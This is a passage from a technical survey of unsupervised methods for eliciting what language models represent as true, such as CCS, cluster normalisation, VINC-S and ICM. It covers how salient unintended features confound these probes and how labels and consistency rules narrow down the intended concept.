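The difference between averages has its own weakness, because it includes every feature whose average differs between the classes. Suppose a layer of a Pong player represents the value and the ball's side along perpendicular directions. In winning positions the value is 1 and the ball's side averages 0.8, and in losing positions they are −1 and −0.8. The difference between averages is then (2, 1.6). Pushing the layer's activations along this direction changes both features, and the paddle may move differently only because of the ball's side. Pushing along a random direction would have almost no effect, so comparing the two would appear to confirm that the network uses the value.

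The successful pushes in Grid have this problem. Marking a cell as blocked changes the value of a move, but it also changes what the model represents about that cell. Luo and colleagues say they do not assume that only the value changes. A push learned from such pairs might work by making the model act as if an obstacle were in the way, without involving any representation of value.

Overlapping directions cause similar confusion, even if the researcher has found exactly the right direction for a feature. If the directions for two features have a cosine similarity of 0.6, moving the activation 1 unit along one changes the reading along the other by 0.6. For activations that are sums of a few features, *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) proves a bound on how far the output after an intervention can be from the correct one. The bound is tighter when the features' directions are closer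 to perpendicular.

In Grid, moving the goal would help separate value from obstacles, because it changes the value of every move but leaves the obstacles where they are. The matrix B learned from blocked cells should also predict the resulting change in activations if it captures value, but not if it captures only obstacles.

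## Attempts to rule out unintended features: normalisation, extra rules and a few labels

An intervention can expose an unintended feature only after a search has returned it. Several groups have tried to keep searches from returning such features. Most of this work concerns truth in language models, where researchers can measure whether a fix works by planting competing features, such as the word "Banana" or Alice's opinion.

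### Normalising within clusters

CCS normalises the activations by subtracting a separate average for each of the two endings of a contrast pair. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues do this separately for each group of similar questions. To find these groups, they average the activations of the two texts in each pair and cluster the averages. They then run CCS or PCA on the normalised activations.

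Normalising each cluster separately removes the planted rival feature, the product of the label and the added word, which ordinary normalisation leaves in place. In a cluster that contains only "Shed" questions, this product is 1 for every "positive" text and −1 for every "negative" one, so subtracting the cluster's average for each label reduces it to 0 for every text.

The correct answer is also a product, the label times the sentiment of the review, and normalisation preserves it only if each cluster mixes favourable and unfavourable reviews. Sentiment, like the added word, is the same in both texts of a pair, so it can affect the clusters too. If the clusters happened to follow sentiment, normalisation would remove the answer instead of the word. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the average of a pair must contain no information about the answer, and write that this seems to hold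 in practice. The method still depends on the unintended feature being more salient than the concept, but now in the averages of the pairs.

They tested it on film reviews with the language model Mistral-7B.

| Planted feature | Search | Accuracy with ordinary normalisation | Accuracy with cluster normalisation | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
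| Random word | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The method usually helped on five other models too, although it made results worse on Phi-2 when the prompt included Alice's opinion. It did not reduce sensitivity to the prompt's wording. With either kind of normalisation, CCS was about 10 percentage points more accurate on a set of true and false claims when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor.

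Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce one of the problems they set out to fix. When Alice's dislike of capitalism implied that she would answer wrongly about companies, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla had predicted her answers. None of the probes did so on Mistral-7B, even with ordinary normalisation, and PCA gave the correct answer to every question about companies. The problem did not replicate on two other models either. They suggest that Mistral, which is a tenth of Chinchilla's size, represents Alice's answers less saliently.

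Small models can predict those answers, though. With Alice's examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B's own accuracy on companies fell from 97% to 17%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually gave the answer Alice would give. But the probes read the activations after the text already contains an answer, where Alice's opinion may be less prominent.

### Paraphrases as an extra rule

A true statement stays true when someone rewords it, so a feature for truth should have the same value on every paraphrase. The research group EleutherAI built this rule into a method called VINC-S, published in 2024. It looks for the direction w, of length 1, that maximises

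α · V(w) + γ · N(w) − β · P(w) + σ · S(w)

V measures how much the readings along w vary from question to question. N measures how strongly the readings for a statement and its negation move in opposite directions. P measures how much the readings vary among paraphrases of the same statement. S uses labels and grows with the gap between the average readings for true and false statements. The researcher chooses the four weights, and the best direction is then an eigenvector that a computer can find exactly.

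EleutherAI tested the method on twelve tasks, using models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". It trained the probes on easy questions in Alice's prompts and tested how well they ranked answers to harder questions in Bob's. Averaged over all layers, the best settings had an AUC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the labelled term alone and 0.611 for PCA. Since EleutherAI picked those settings by their scores on this same test, even this small advantage is probably overstated. EleutherAI describes the experiments as largely unsuccessful and concludes only that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful".

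The negation term N made the results worse. This is surprising, because Schouten and Bloem had matched or beaten PCA with an eigenproblem that uses essentially the same quantity. But the tests differed in that Schouten and Bloem did not test whether a probe would carry over from truthful prompts to untruthful ones, and EleutherAI read the activations at a position in the text that the fine-tuning had not covered.

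The small gain from paraphrases has a simpler explanation. The paraphrase rule removes features of wording, such as sentence length or the presence of a particular word, but any feature that depends on meaning satisfies it. One such feature is Bob's wrong answer to a question, which stays the same when someone rewords the question.

Hänni suggests requiring coherence under all the rules of logic and probability. For two statements A and B, this would include

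p(A) + p(B) = p(A and B) + p(A or B)

He recommends starting with combinations of simple statements, such as claims that a famous building's height lies between two numbers, because language models may interpret words like "if" loosely. But someone convinced that the Eiffel Tower is 500 metres tall can assign probabilities to all such statements without breaking any rule.

### Labels that predict one another

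Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a requirement that is not a rule of logic. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. It assigns "True" or "False" to each example and scores the whole set by

U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

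where P is the probability that a language model gives to label yᵢ for example xᵢ. The sum is the mutual predictability of the labels. It is high when the model can infer each label from the rest, which suggests that they all express one concept. The search starts with eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, repairing contradictions as it goes. It sometimes accepts a lower score to avoid getting stuck.

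Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposite claims. The first pair is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the reverse. The second is that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Logically, the two claims in a pair must have opposite labels, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Mutual predictability is lower for the two sets that favour honesty and cheating, or lying and correct code. The other two sets are mirror images of each other, and the model's knowledge of the word "harmless" favours the right one. ICM can therefore choose the sign by itself, unlike CCS.

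After fine-tuning on these labels, Llama models judged solutions to school mathematics problems with 77% accuracy and answers to TruthfulQA with 91%. Fine-tuning on correct labels gave 78% and 92%. CCS reached only 67% and 63%, even when its best layer and sign were chosen afterwards.

Another task tested the method on something people judge poorly. The model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to decide which was the man's. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80%, the same as prompting with correct labels.

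Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which they expected ICM to fail. They imagined a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The sun rule is so simple that a full set of labels based on it might be just as predictable as one based on quality, but nothing in the question leads the search towards that rule.

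The logical rule mattered less than mutual predictability. Removing the rule made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. On Alpaca, where the task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses, the search without the rule nearly always ended up giving every example the same label. The rule therefore served mainly to prevent this degenerate solution. In CCS, by contrast, the confidence term was meant as a safeguard but had most of the effect.

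Later work makes these successes less impressive. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, asked the model for its answers, resolved the contradictions and fine-tuned it on the result. This worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on correct labels for the mathematics problems and Alpaca. On the blog posts, most of the superhuman ability was available by prompting the model without any examples, which gave about 75% accuracy. Wen and colleagues had reported 65%, and the gap may be due to a difference in the prompts.

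Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM itself. With the original settings, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before ICM had labelled 256 examples. Without correct labels, a researcher would not have known when to stop.

### Harder tests with realistic rivals

All these tests used fairly convenient data, with about as many true claims as false ones and no rival more salient than the truth, except where someone had planted it. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removed these conveniences. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters and compared several kinds of method:

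- **Prompting:** asking the model directly, or "bootstrapping", which feeds its answers back as examples for the next round.
- **Probes without labels:** CCS and PCA.
- **Easy-to-hard probes:** probes trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, in the hope that they would also work on harder questions.
- **Combinations:** probes trained on the CCS loss and the easy labels together.
- **Ensembles:** weighted sums of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components. The weights depended either on whether each probe agreed with the majority so far, or on how well it did on the easy comparisons.

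They also trained probes on correct labels to see what was achievable. The table gives the main results.

| Data | What the method should find | Difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of solutions to mathematics problems | The correct solution | A professor's stated answer, chosen at random | Most methods lost over 10 points |
| The same pairs | The correct solution | Extra punctuation in one solution | Most changed by less than 5 points |
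| The same pairs | The correct solution | One solution in the past or future tense | Most changed by less than 2 points |
| Political statements (LIAR) | Factual correctness | Political leaning | All except ensembles of principal components followed the leaning more closely |
| Online comments (Civil Comments) | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity | All except bootstrapping followed toxicity about as closely or more so |
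| Sequences of computer commands (Ctrl-Z) | Malicious commands | 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe | No AUC above 0.75, except 0.87 for the easy-to-hard probe on the larger model |
| Mathematics mixed with political opinions | Correct solutions, with intermediate scores for opinions | Opinions have no correct answer | All were roughly as confident about opinions as about mathematics |

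Canavan and colleagues attribute the difference between the three planted cues to salience, since a professor's opinion probably affects a language model more than tense or punctuation does. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably help CCS and PCA avoid the professor cue, possibly because the professor's answer is a different number in each question, whereas "Shed" is always the same word. Whether the professor's answer matches the first or second solution may therefore not divide the averaged activations into neat clusters.

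The results on LIAR and Civil Comments are more worrying because the unintended features were already in the data, not added by experimenters, and the prompt named the intended concept. Different fixes worked on the two datasets. Ensembles of principal components avoided picking up political leaning but not toxicity, and a researcher without labels could not have known which method to trust.

The labels from number comparisons may have helped little on LIAR because they have no political leaning. If a feature never varies in the labelled examples, the labels cannot rule it out. On the computer commands, the easy-to-hard probe had the advantage of never using the unbalanced training set. With the smaller model, however, its AUC was only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 on balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, attributes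 the poor results on balanced data to other salient features, such as text length.

Unbalanced data should cause a particular problem for CCS and PCA. If every claim in the training set is correct, every text ending in "True" is true and every text ending in "False" is false. Truth then coincides with the ending, and normalisation removes both. As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse on mathematics when all the training solutions were correct. The same argument applies when all the solutions are wrong, but in that case CCS and PCA did as well as on balanced data or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it.

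The test for overconfidence mixed equal numbers of truth scores for mathematics and for political opinions, and measured what share of the total variance came from variation within the mathematics scores. The share is 100% if every opinion gets the average mathematics score, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. No method without labels for the task reached 60%. CCS had mostly learned to distinguish mathematics from politics. Bootstrapping worked well on mathematics, but marked all the liberal opinions as correct.

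### Supervision in methods called label-free

Many of the methods in these comparisons used some labels. Burns and colleagues, EleutherAI, and Canavan and colleagues all used them to choose the sign of a probe. Scoville, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*, consider CCS semi-supervised for this reason. They instead briefly train the probe, before the search begins, on the activations for descriptions of the two possible answers, with targets of 1 and 0. This usually gives the probe the correct sign, though they acknowledge it can fail. They then train several probes and keep the most confident one. That choice needs no labels, but it would not protect against a planted word, which a probe can detect with complete confidence.

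Researchers also often use labels to choose which layer to search. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS had done best on unmodified mathematics problems, which they could identify only by using the correct answers. The choice of layer can affect how well a probe generalises. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that probes trained in 2026 on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards.

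In those layers, a probe gives a high reading to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". This breaks the negation rule, so a researcher could notice it without labels. A researcher could therefore sometimes use a rule instead of labels to choose the layer.

Labels can also enter through the rules. For TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues counted two answers to the same question as consistent only if they were given the same label when their true labels matched and different labels when they didn't. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that one obviously false answer can then determine the labels of all the others. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to label five answers, but this rule allows only two, so it supplies four of the five bits needed.

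Such contributions can be compared by counting the most information that each could pass to the search.

| Where supervision enters | Example | Information, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the sign | CCS, VINC-S | 1 bit |
| Choosing one of 32 layers | Canavan and colleagues | 5 bits |
| Grouping answers by their true labels | ICM on TruthfulQA | k − 1 bits for a question with k answers |
| Supplying a reward of 0 or 1 | The Bellman probe for language models | 1 bit per completed answer |
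| Building contrast pairs | "Yes" and "No" endings | No answers, but knowledge of which texts are opposites |

The first two amounts are tiny compared with a thousand labels, but they can change a result completely. The wrong sign turns 80% accuracy into 20%. Choosing data also requires information that may not be available in practice. For example, building a balanced set with one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem requires knowing which solutions are correct.

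### Rules and labels on one scale

Hänni counts each label as one more property a feature must have, so supervised and unsupervised probing are two ends of one scale. The number of properties roughly measures how many bits it takes to pick out a concept.

Suppose 16 features satisfy the negation rule and are equally likely to be the target. Identifying the target takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A yes-or-no label provides 1 bit if it rules out half the remaining features, so four well-chosen labels are enough. If paraphrase invariance excludes 12 of the 16 features, it provides 2 bits, as much as two such labels, without requiring any known answers. If all 16 features satisfy it, it provides no information, however many paraphrases are tested.

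With linear probes, one rule can replace many labels. In the earlier example of a layer with 512 units, the player swap left a 112-dimensional space of directions. An exact numerical label removes at most one dimension, so it would take at least 400 labels to narrow the space as much as the swap did. More mirror-image positions would not reduce it further, but 112 suitably varied labels would fix the remaining weights.

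Errors make labels less informative. If a yes-or-no label is right 80% of the time and its errors are random, it carries about 0.28 bits, so it takes three or four such labels to provide one bit. Systematic errors are worse. If engineers always overlook the same kind of fault, their labels will favour a feature that represents what the engineers believe over one that represents the truth, and collecting more of these labels will strengthen that preference.

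Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a formula that puts description length and labels together. For a set of answers that takes L bits to describe using a language model's predictions, they subtract a penalty from its accuracy on N labelled questions:

√[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

Here δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.11 for a set of answers that takes 10 bits to describe and 1 for a set that takes 1,000 bits. A penalty of 1 leaves no guarantee. Answers that fit together well under the model's predictions take fewer bits to describe, so they need fewer labels to confirm them. With no labels, N is 0 and the formula gives no guarantee.

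Their theorem supports using a pretrained model for these predictions because the model approximates the process that generated the data. Qiu and colleagues call the procedure semi-supervised, since the pretrained model already contains the supervision. That supervision comes largely from human-written text, so a common misconception may take fewer bits to describe than the truth.

Labels are therefore most useful for questions on which the remaining candidates disagree. For example, to distinguish the truth about computer code from engineers' opinions of it, a researcher could insert subtle faults into working programs. The researcher would know the correct label for each program even if engineers who saw only the result missed the fault.
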